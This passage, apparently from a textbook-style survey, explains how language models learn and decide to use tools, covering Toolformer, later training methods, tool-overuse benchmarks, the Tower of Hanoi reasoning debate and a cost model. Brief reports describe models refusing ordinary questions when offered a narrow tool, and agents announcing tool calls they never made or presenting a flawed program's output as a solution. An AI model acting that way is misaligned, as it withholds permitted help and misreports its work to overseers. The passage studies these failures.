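A call stays in the data if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator.

Suppose the loss is 3.2 with no call, 3.0 with the call but no result, and 1.4 with both. Then L⁻ is 3.0, L⁺ is 1.4 and the gain is 1.6, so a threshold of 1.0 keeps the call and a threshold of 2.0 drops it. With natural logarithms, a gain of 1.6 means the next five tokens became about five times as likely on a weighted geometric average (e^1.6 ≈ 5).

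L⁻ uses the lower of two losses because a query can help the model predict the following words even without the tool's result. The model writes each query with access to the whole passage, including the words it will then have to predict. In the example, the query alone reduces the loss by 0.2, and the rule excludes that reduction from the gain.

Schick and colleagues print several calls with their gains and their own verdict on whether each was useful.

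| Passage | Call and result | Gain | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the Nile, just before the figure | Question answering: "What is the approximate length of the Nile?" → 6,853 km | 2.08 | Yes |
| A web page headed "Catch this fast train to success!" | Wikipedia search: "Fast train success" → an article about a 1971 pop single | 0.92 | No |
| A caption for pictures of an Easter egg hunt | Calendar → Friday, April 19, 2013 | 0.33 | Yes |
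| A medical report on 85 patients (23%) | Calculator: 85 / 23 → 3.70 | −0.02 | No |

The Nile call supplies the number that the passage is about to give. The calculator call divides a count by a percentage, and the result is irrelevant to the rest of the sentence. The filter errs in the middle rows, where the irrelevant pop single only narrowly misses the threshold and the useful date falls well short. Schick and colleagues argue that a little noise in the surviving calls is useful because it keeps the model from relying blindly on every result.

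Toolformer put the surviving calls and their results back into their passages and trained GPT-J on the annotated text by ordinary next-token prediction, with at most 25,000 examples per tool. The text was otherwise unchanged, so the training should not have damaged the model's general ability. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, supports this. On Wikipedia text, it was 10.3 whether the model had trained on web pages with calls or on the same pages without them. The original GPT-J had 9.9, so the choice of web pages made the model slightly worse, and adding the calls made no further difference.

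At run time, the trained model generates text until it finishes a query and produces an arrow. The control code then pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes generation.

### Results against a model 26 times larger

All the tests were zero-shot, and they mainly compared Toolformer with the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table also includes GPT-J after further training on the same web pages without tool calls, and Toolformer with its tool calls switched off.

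| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J, more web text | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| T-REx (completing a fact) | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
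| MLQA (six languages, mean) | 11.3 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| TempLAMA (facts that change) | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Dateset (date calculations) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on arithmetic, where it used the calculator for 97.9% of problems, and on completing facts, where it used the question-answering tool for 98.1% of the T-REx statements. It did worse than GPT-3 on general question answering. The researchers had disabled the question-answering tool for those tests because it would have made them trivial, so the model used Wikipedia search instead. They attribute the lower scores to a search engine that often returned poor matches and to the model's inability to rephrase a query or look further down the results, both of which a ReAct loop allows.

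The gain on Dateset, which asks questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, came from the calendar tool. The calendar doesn't explain the small gain on TempLAMA, which asks about facts that change over time, because the model called it for only 0.2% of those questions. Using the calendar there would have taken one call to get the date and a second to look up the fact for that date, but the set-up allowed only one call per question.

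GPT-3 was a weak baseline in two of these tests. On MLQA, where the paragraph is in English and the question in another language, it failed mostly because it didn't answer in English as instructed. When both were in English, it scored between 23.6 and 27.2. On arithmetic, the prompt ended with "The answer is", which left no room for working, so GPT-3's 14.0 is a direct-prompting score. The paper doesn't compare Toolformer with chain-of-thought prompting, which had already helped PaLM-540B a great deal on similar problems.

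### Where the gain came from

On ASDiv, the score rose from 7.5 to 9.6 with training on more web text, to 14.8 with training on calls, and to 40.4 with the calls switched on. Using the calculator accounts for 25.6 of the 32.9 points gained. Training on calls added 5.2 points even when the model made none. Schick and colleagues suspect that the model picked up some arithmetic from the many worked results in its training text, which the training objective required it to predict. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), the model also pauses to look facts up in a database, but the training loss skips the returned values to discourage memorization.

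On T-REx, nearly all the gain came from the question-answering tool, Atlas, which is itself a trained language model. Atlas retrieves documents before answering and had been fine-tuned on Natural Questions. Toolformer's score of 53.5 mostly reflects how well Atlas answered questions that GPT-J wrote. It shows that GPT-J could pass the question on in usable form, but the comparison with GPT-3 is between a model of 175 billion parameters and GPT-J's 6.7 billion plus Atlas. The paper doesn't report how Atlas would have done alone.

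Toolformer gained little from calling a translator. In their survey *What Are Tools Anyway?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) averaged Toolformer's gains over the original GPT-J by task and got 30.4 points for mathematics, 14.7 for completing facts, 13.0 for dates, 5.8 for question answering and −0.2 for the multilingual test. The multilingual loss came from finetuning on web text, which hurt GPT-J in several languages. Enabling tool calls raised the multilingual average by 0.9 points. The survey attributes the poor result to the translator being another language model, usually a smaller one than its caller, whereas a calculator does something language models are bad at. This is a plausible reason for the small gain from the calls, but it doesn't explain the overall loss.

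The decoding rule also contributed. Schick and colleagues opened a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, whereas greedy decoding would have required it to be the most likely. WebQuestions, in the table below, is another set of factual questions.

| Marker must be among the top | T-REx, questions with a call | T-REx score | WebQuestions, questions with a call | WebQuestions score |
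|---|---|---|---|---|
| (calls off) | 0% | 34.9 | 0% | 18.9 |
| 1 | 40.3% | 47.8 | 8.5% | 19.3 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 99.3% | 26.3 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 100% | 26.3 |

On WebQuestions, almost all of the gain depends on the altered decoding rule. With greedy decoding, the model hardly ever called a tool, and its score barely changed.

With greedy decoding, the model called mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong without a tool, which shows that it had learned something about when to call. On T-REx, it got 44.3% of questions right where it made no call, compared with 34.9% of all questions when calls were turned off. Its accuracy without a tool on the 40.3% of questions where it did call must therefore have been about 21% (0.403 × 21 + 0.597 × 44.3 ≈ 34.9), and the calls raised this to 53%. Under the top-ten rule, the model loses this selectivity and calls on nearly every question.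 The headline scores are therefore good evidence that training taught GPT-J to write usable calls, but only weak evidence that it taught the model to decide when to make them.

### The size threshold

Schick and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of the tools on four GPT-2 models, which had 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The two smallest did about as well without tools as with them. The benefit appeared at around 775 million parameters, except that Wikipedia search helped smaller models too, perhaps because it is easy to use. This threshold is rough because only two smaller models were tested, and it is specific to this training data and these tools.

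Larger models also did better without tools, but they used the tools better too, so tools still greatly improved the results of GPT-J, the largest model trained to use them.

### The limits and their causes

Toolformer can't use one tool's output as another tool's input. The researchers sampled the calls for each tool independently, so the training data contains no examples of chained calls. The model is also limited to one call per input, which would prevent chaining even if it had learned how. The limit is meant to stop it from calling tools repeatedly without ever answering.

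A small change in the wording of the input can also determine whether Toolformer calls a tool. Schick and colleagues find this unsurprising because language models are generally sensitive to their prompts.

Useful calculator calls were very rare, even though the team had already narrowed the documents to those with suitable numbers, for instance where one number is the result of an operation on two others nearby. Processing more than a million documents yielded 3,680 examples at the 0.5 threshold. A threshold of 1.0 would have left 994, and 2.0 only 138, compared with 13,944 for Wikipedia search at the same threshold. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists 3.9 billion training tokens for mathematics, against 0.5 to 1.1 billion for each of the other tasks. Schick and colleagues suggest running the procedure repeatedly, so that a model that has learned to make calls can produce better candidates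 for the next round.

The filter compares losses and ignores how much computation a call requires, so a call to a small script and a call to a large neural network count the same if they improve the prediction equally.

The filter also limits which tools the method can use. All five return information that might appear next on a web page. The filter wouldn't work for a tool that sends emails or deletes files, because the next five tokens of an old web page can't show whether the action was a good idea. Running huge numbers of sampled calls to such a tool would also be reckless.

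### The same recipe on stronger models

Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison between Toolformer and chain of thought in *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*. One of them had worked on Toolformer. They applied Toolformer's training method to Llama 2 models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They also trained a version on worked solutions to math problems instead of web pages.

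| Method | 7B, single answer | 7B, majority of 16 | 70B, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot chain of thought | 24.0 | 27.9 | 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned chain of thought | 35.4 | 39.1 | 60.5 |
| Toolformer, web pages | 23.7 | 24.6 | 52.5 |
| Toolformer, mathematics | 36.0 | 35.3 | 61.0 |
| Chain-of-Abstraction | 38.3 | 40.8 | 62.3 |

In its original form, Toolformer did no better than prompting with a few examples and no calculator, and on the 70-billion-parameter model it did worse. Training it on mathematics fixed most of that, but fine-tuning on the same kind of solutions without a tool gave almost the same single-answer score. On the smaller model, the two scores differed by 0.6 points, or eight questions out of 1,319. With majority voting, the model without a calculator scored almost four points higher.

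Human reviewers checked 200 of the smaller model's few-shot answers and found an arithmetic error in 17.3% of them and a reasoning error in 70.3%. A calculator can fix only the arithmetic errors. ASDiv and SVAMP have shorter problems that depend more on correct arithmetic, which may be why Toolformer looked so strong on them in 2023.

Gao and colleagues proposed Chain-of-Abstraction to let a model use the result of one tool call in the next, which Toolformer can't do. The model writes a whole solution with placeholders, such as 20 + 35 = y1 followed by 90 − y1 = y2, and an equation solver fills them in afterwards, so the model doesn't have to stop at each call. It answered mathematics questions about 1.47 times as fast as the tool-using baselines. However, the model commits to its plan before it has seen any result, which suits arithmetic better than an open-ended search.

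Chat models soon made Toolformer's special training look unnecessary for using a calculator. In *Llama 2* (2023), a chat model with a calculator but no training in tool use scored 67.1 on ASDiv and 69.2 on SVAMP, against Toolformer's 40.4 and 29.4. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the underlying model was much better and the paper gives no score without the calculator. Gao and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model without tools, using a few-shot chain of thought, and it scored 65.9 and 70.6. If the *Llama 2* result came from a model of that size, the calculator added almost nothing.

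### What became of the loss filter

Most later work that trains models on tool-use data they generated themselves dropped Toolformer's filter. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3 8B answer questions with optional tools and kept the runs that ended in a correct answer. This is simpler, but it requires questions with known answers and doesn't check whether the tool made a difference.

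That check mattered in their experiments. When they trained only on correct runs that included a call, the model went from using a tool on 7% of GSM8K questions to 75%, and its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. Adding correct runs without a call brought accuracy back to 64.6% and tool use down to 5%. On the final test, the model trained on the mixture beat the same model without tools by 3.7 points on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, and by 1.4 on TriviaQA, but scored 1.9 points lower on GSM8K and 0.5 lower on Natural Questions.

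Luo and colleagues also tried a method closer to Toolformer's comparison. They picked questions that the model got right with tools and wrong without them, and trained it to prefer the responses that used tools. This stricter filter did worse than the simple mixture on all four tests, although they used little data and ran a single round.

*TOOLVERIFIER* (Mekala, Weston and colleagues, 2024) aims to choose well among new tools from their names and descriptions alone, which Toolformer never attempted. Its training tools were fictional and returned nothing, so it could not have used a loss filter. Instead, the researchers had Llama models generate tools, user requests and reasons for choosing a tool, checked the data by hand, and trained on 555 examples covering 173 tools. At run time, the model picks its top two candidates, writes a question to distinguish them, and answers it before deciding.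 A similar check then determines the call's arguments. On 17 real tools absent from training, it produced a correct call 89.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% without the checks and 76.4% for the best prompting baseline.

Larger efforts also moved away from annotating web pages. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the ToolACE and APIGen datasets consist of invented tools and dialogues, and each example has to pass checks on its format, execution and meaning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta first fine-tuned Llama 3 on synthetic tool calls from earlier versions of the model, then relied on human annotators. The annotators moved from single calls to dialogues and then to multi-step tasks, which supplied the chains of calls that Toolformer's data lacked.

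Later work on reinforcement learning for search agents uses the comparison behind Toolformer's filter as a reward. *IG-Search* (2026) and *A²TGPO* (2026) use it to score individual steps in a search, and *Dr. Free* (2026) uses it to score the practice questions an agent trains on.

| Work | Text to predict | Condition with the tool | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Next five tokens of a web page | Call and result | No call, or call without result, whichever predicts better |
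| *IG-Search* | Correct answer | Documents the search returned | Random documents |
| *A²TGPO* | Correct answer | After the tool call | Before it |
| *Dr. Free* | Correct answer | Intended evidence | The strongest alternative context, such as the question alone |

*Dr. Free* is the closest to the original rule because it also measures the gain against the strongest available comparison and gives credit only when the gain is positive. All three newer methods predict a known answer instead of the next few words, so they can credit a search for a fact that becomes useful only several steps later.

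## Deciding when tools help current models

Toolformer had to train GPT-J to write tool calls. Models released in 2025 and 2026 generally come with that skill, and a developer can add a new tool just by describing it. Knowing which questions a tool will help with is harder. In one comparison, a code interpreter raised a model's accuracy by 51 points on hard questions and lowered it by 11 on easy ones. Some models also perform worse when offered a tool they don't need, even if they rarely call it.

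### Structured calls and code

The developer describes each tool in a schema that gives its name, purpose and argument types. A currency converter, for example, might take a number for the amount and text for the two currency codes. The control code places the schemas in the model's context along with the user's request. The model then either replies in ordinary text or writes a structured call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments in a fixed format, usually JSON. If the model writes a call, the control code runs the tool and the reason-act loop continues.

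The fixed format lets the control code reject malformed calls, but the code can't catch a well-formed call with a wrong value, such as a request to convert 1,000 dollars when the user asked about 100.

A model can also act by writing code. One program can repeat a step a thousand times or feed one result into the next operation without calling the model again. The idea dates from late 2022, when two groups proposed program-aided prompting as PAL and Program of Thoughts. In Program of Thoughts, the model writes Python and an outside interpreter runs it to get the answer (Song, Yue and Zhang, *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, 2025). For the cafeteria problem described earlier, the program would only need to print 23 − 20 + 6, though the model would still have to work out which operations the problem requires.

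### Training with an interpreter in the loop

Developers now commonly teach tool use through reinforcement learning that rewards the final result. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a Python interpreter and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

They began with written solutions to mathematics problems, replaced calculations done by hand with code and its output, and discarded any solution that ended in a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on these examples gave the model a basic ability to use the interpreter. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as follows:

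1. The model reasons in text, t₁, and writes a piece of code, c₁.
2. When the model closes the code block, generation pauses and a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, executes it.
3. The control code inserts the output or error message, f₁, and the model continues. The finished record, called a rollout, is (t₁, c₁, f₁, t₂, c₂, f₂, …, answer).
4. A simple program gives the rollout a reward of +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

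The reward takes no account of how many calls the model made or whether its code ran. The training algorithm, PPO, then adjusts the model to increase the average over tokens of

mₜ · min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

Here ρₜ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. The advantage Aₜ is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The clip removes the incentive to move ρₜ further than ε from 1, which keeps each update small. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for tokens the interpreter returned.

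Without the mask, a successful rollout would also train the model to write the interpreter's output, which could encourage it to make up results. *R-Search* (2025), which trains a model to use a search engine, masks retrieved documents because the model didn't produce them and they add noise to the update. It doesn't mask the evidence the model writes in its own words after reading the documents. *Search-R1* (2025) tested masking on a 7-billion-parameter model and found it consistently improved accuracy and made training more stable.

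Feng and colleagues compared ReTool with the same model trained by reinforcement learning without an interpreter. The table gives accuracy in percent on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning only, with interpreter | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
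| Reinforcement learning, with interpreter | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The text-only model had its own round of fine-tuning, then 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 400 for ReTool, so it wasn't short of training. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gains amount to about eight problems in 2024 and four in 2025. The scores are averages over 32 runs, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

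Average response length fell from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 during training because short programs replaced long calculations. Feng and colleagues say that the model learned when and how to call the interpreter. But by the end of training, nearly 98% of its responses contained code. Using code that often may be right for competition mathematics, but it gives little evidence that the model can identify when the tool is unnecessary.

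### The same models on easy and hard questions

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using ReTool and other models on GSM8K. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. A question counted as easy for that model if at least half of its answers were right, and as hard otherwise. The researchers then made tools available without requiring their use. The most recent models in the comparison, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, have since been superseded.

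| Model | Easy, without → with tools | Hard, without → with tools | Calls per question, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 → 86.5 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 → 79.7 | 16.9 → 52.8 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 → 91.8 | 13.0 → 12.2 | 3.09 / 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 8.9 | 0.70 / 0.58 |

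ReTool-32B made about three tool calls per question whether it needed them or not, and the tools didn't help even on the hard questions. The interpreter was very useful on AIME but may help little on GSM8K, where the arithmetic is simple and misreading the problem is a more likely mistake.

The method exaggerates both the losses and the gains because it uses the same scores to sort the questions and to measure performance without tools. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting a question right and happens to succeed six times out of eight. The question counts as easy with a score of 75%, but eight new attempts would average 50% even without tools. Hard questions tend to improve on a second test for the same reason. A second run without tools would have shown how much of each change was luck, but Zeng and colleagues don't report one.

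Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem by estimating each question's difficulty from 1,024 attempts. Tools still lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions it already got right more than about 80% of the time. They helped most on questions it got right 20 to 40% of the time, or about 10 to 30% for Gemini 3. So the pattern in the table is probably real for these models, though smaller than shown.

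A search tool supplies facts instead of calculations. *Search-R1* reports significant gains on seven datasets from training with a live search engine. The benefit depends on whether the model already knows the answer, which fits Luo and colleagues' earlier finding that tools helped most with obscure subjects.

### Long puzzles, with and without code

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which seemed to show a hard limit on reasoning models. They gave the models puzzles of increasing size and no tools. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks reliably, but accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. Near that point they also wrote less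 reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test. Some models had deliberately stopped listing moves, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so the models were bound to fail it. Lawsen also asked several models to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

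Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the stacks of more than 12 disks, but they stood by their main finding. The output limit can't explain the illegal moves, because an eight-disk solution of 255 moves fits easily within it and the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50.

Small errors that accumulate over many moves might explain the collapse in accuracy on Tower of Hanoi. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would still have only a 44% chance of finishing 13 disks without a mistake. At 99% per move, the chance is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and practically zero for ten. This decline looks much like the observed collapse, but it involves no sudden loss of ability. Accumulated errors don't explain the results on River Crossing with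 three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves and the models failed as early as the fourth.

Song and colleagues tested whether code removes the problem. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi in five attempts.

| Method | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Written notes carried between steps | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code that the model traces by itself | 3 | 0 | 0 |
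| Code that Python runs | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Writing the solution as code helped only when an interpreter ran it. The other three models, two of which weren't reasoning models, also solved every stack with Python.

The results on two other puzzles are harder to trust. DeepSeek-R1 with Python supposedly solved River Crossing four times out of five with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but by Lawsen's account those puzzles have no solution, so either the set-up or the check must be wrong. In Checker Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of checkers, no model succeeded with any method, even with three checkers on each side. That board has only 140 possible arrangements, so a short search program should find the answer. The failures could come from the models' programs or from the way the researchers prompted and scored the models.

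A model that can run code may still follow a flawed plan. Khan and colleagues gave two models with Python a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which is too large to solve by trying every option. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a flawed strategy and presented its output as the solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also started with a flawed strategy, but it simulated the crossing, found that it failed and switched to a strategy that worked. This is a single comparison, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

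Apple excluded tools because the models had probably seen programs for these puzzles in training, so running one would reveal little about their ability to reason through the steps. That is sensible for a test of unaided reasoning, but a developer who just wants the puzzle solved should let the model write code. *The Deterministic Horizon* reaches a similar conclusion about tasks in which one wrong step ruins the answer. It found that leading models became less accurate as their written reasoning grew longer, and it puts the threshold for delegating to a tool at roughly 19 to 31 steps.

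### Harm from tools that a model doesn't need

Zeng and colleagues attribute the losses on easy questions to calls that fill the context with useless text, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures for GPT-5.2, which made 0.10 calls per easy question and lost 4.3 points. At most 10% of its answers can have involved a call, so for calls to explain the whole loss, over 40% of those answers would have had to change from right to wrong. Part of the loss may be due to chance in how the questions were sorted. Having the tool available may also lower accuracy, even when the model doesn't call it.

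Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They wrote 500 simple questions in ten subjects and paired each subject with a tool that couldn't answer them. For example, they paired "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" with a tool that looks up current astronomical data. Each model answered the questions both with and without the tool available.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool offered | Questions with a call | Correct, tool offered with instruction |
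|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Across the six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when a tool was offered. Flash-Lite lost 76 points, even though it called the tool on fewer than 8% of questions. It could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when offered a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Some models seem to treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may discuss. Two of the six were hardly affected, so offering tools doesn't always cause this problem. The researchers ran each question only once per condition, and newer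 models may behave differently.

The last column shows the effect of a short instruction in the system prompt. The instruction tells the model that tools are optional, that they don't limit the questions it may answer, and that it should answer directly when no tool fits. Average accuracy rose to 88.0%. Paturi and colleagues warn that the instruction can also discourage calls that a model needs. On questions that required the tool, GPT-OSS's use of it fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. But the six models' average accuracy on those questions rose from 79.7% to 88.2%, mainly because of large gains by Llama and Flash-Lite. The instruction takes little effort to try, but the developer needs to test it both on questions that require the tool and on questions that don't.

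Prompts that simply discourage tool use are riskier. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that they reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Asking models to reason before acting also suppressed needed calls, and two Llama models began to announce calls without ever producing a valid one. As a result, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. This failure would be visible in a log of executed calls but not in the model's own account of its work.

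Training can also make models overuse tools. Zeng and colleagues found that when training rewarded only the final answer, as in ReTool, the number of tool calls kept growing and ended up 65% higher. Rewarding efficiency as well cut calls by 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. Models can underuse tools too. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions they almost never got right without tools.

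Tools can raise a model's average accuracy even when many of its tool calls don't help. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined models that call image tools, for instance to zoom in on part of a picture, and changed parts of their runs to see whether the returned images affected the answers. Across six models and five benchmarks, there were many runs in which the model called a tool but didn't use the result, and others in which it used the result but planned its calls poorly. Most of the accuracy gain came from a minority of runs in which the model used tools with good judgment.

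### Conversations that need several calls

Two benchmarks measure different parts of tool use. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mainly checks whether a model writes the right calls with the right arguments, including when it needs several calls at once, when no tool fits, and in multi-turn conversations. τ-bench tests whether a model acting as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline can follow a written policy, talk to a simulated customer and leave the company's records in the correct state.

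The scores below are from *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, February 2026). Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is a guide to what the benchmarks measure, not to how well the best current models perform.

| Model | BFCL v3 overall | BFCL v3 multi-turn | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.8 | 36.1 | 73.5 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 48.4 | 78.3 | 41.2 |
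| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 50.0 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| xLAM2-70B | 78.4 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 38.8 |
| xLAM2-8B | 72.0 | 69.1 | 50.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 23.2 |
| D-CORE-8B | 77.7 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 44.4 |

BFCL and τ-bench rank models very differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest overall BFCL score in the table and the highest τ-bench retail score. xLAM2-70B, a model specialized for tool use, has the highest BFCL score but does much worse than o1 on τ-bench. A high BFCL score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a customer's whole request.

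Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, did well on single requests but badly in BFCL's longer conversations. To find out why, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 attempts at each task and sorted the model's thoughts into four types: dividing the task, revising earlier ideas, checking results and drawing conclusions. In the longer conversations, the model repeatedly revised its ideas but hardly ever divided the task into steps, which they call "lazy reasoning" even though the outputs were long. Prompting the model to divide the task and follow the steps in order improved its results considerably.

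D-CORE trains the model to do this without the prompt. The model receives a task and a correct sequence of tool calls, divides the task into subtasks, then reasons through each subtask and writes the calls. Xu and colleagues join the pieces into one record, discard it if the calls don't match the correct sequence, and fine-tune the model on 40,000 of the records that remain. They call this stage self-distillation because the model learns from its own reasoning.

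Reinforcement learning follows, but fine-tuning creates an obstacle. The model's attempts at a given task become so alike that they earn nearly identical rewards. Under the group comparison described earlier for DeepSeek-R1, their advantages are then close to zero and the model stops learning. D-CORE replaces a vanishing advantage with a small bonus:

min(αH, δ)

H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that token, which is high when several continuations are about equally likely. The constant α sets the size of the bonus, and δ caps it. The bonus favors uncertain tokens, where the model tends to reconsider its approach.

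| Training of Qwen3-8B | BFCL v3 multi-turn | τ-bench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Self-distillation only | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| Self-distillation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Self-distillation, then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Self-distillation made the biggest difference on BFCL, and reinforcement learning helped much more after self-distillation than alone. The bonus lowered the score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by 3.6 points and raised it on τ-bench by 2.4. Lazy reasoning fell from 45% of the wrong multi-turn answers to 6%.

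Better decomposition may not have caused the whole improvement, because the model also learned from the training records which calls were correct. Long reasoning isn't essential for these tasks either, since xLAM2-8B, which doesn't reason at length, beat D-CORE-8B on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 69.1 to 63.8. But D-CORE did better on unfamiliar tasks. On ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark outside its training data, it scored 75.2, against 65.9 for the original Qwen3-8B and 34.8 for xLAM2-8B.

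### When a call is worth making

Let a₀ be the model's accuracy alone, a₁ its accuracy with the tool, V the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and c the cost of the call, including the extra tokens and delay. The call is worth making if

V(a₁ − a₀) > c

If a right answer is worth $1, Gemini 3's results in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues make the tool worth up to 51 cents per hard question (0.629 − 0.119 = 0.510). On easy questions, using the tool loses 11.5 cents per question even if it is free.

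A developer who can't tell the two kinds apart in advance has to decide for the whole mixture. If a share h of the questions is hard, the tool pays for itself when

0.510h − 0.115(1 − h) > c/V

A free tool is worth using only if more than 18% of the questions are hard. If the tool costs 2 cents per question, that threshold rises to about 22%. GPT-5.2 gained much less on hard questions, so even a free tool breaks even only when about 42% are hard. ReTool-32B lost accuracy on both hard and easy questions, so no mix of the two would justify the tool.

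Developers should measure the accuracies a₀ and a₁ on their own questions, using separate runs from those that sort the questions by difficulty. When measuring a₁, they need to include questions on which the model had the tool but didn't call it, because merely offering a tool can lower accuracy.

For a single new question, the control code can estimate a₀ from how often sampled answers agree, as one of the ReAct hybrids did. This is worthwhile only if the extra samples cost less than the tool calls they save. It doesn't work for facts that change, such as exchange rates, because every sample may repeat the same outdated figure. For those questions, a₀ is close to zero even when the samples agree, so the model should call the tool whenever Va₁ is greater than c.

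## Searching over partial solutions: Tree of Thoughts

In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps, judges how promising each one looks and continues from the best, so one bad step need not ruin the answer. It uses no outside tools. Yao and colleagues published the method in May 2023, seven months after ReAct, which Shunyu Yao also led. With GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, it raised the success rate on an arithmetic puzzle to 74%, from 4% with a single chain of thought. The gain is smaller against stronger baselines in the same paper.

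The idea behind Tree of Thoughts dates from the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues described problem solving as a search through a tree, where each node is a partial solution and each branch is an operation that changes it. Such a search needs a heuristic, a rough guide to which node to explore next. Programmers wrote the heuristic by hand for the chess computer Deep Blue, while the Go program AlphaGo learned one from data. In Tree of Thoughts, the language model provides the heuristic by reasoning in words about each partial solution.

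### Four design choices

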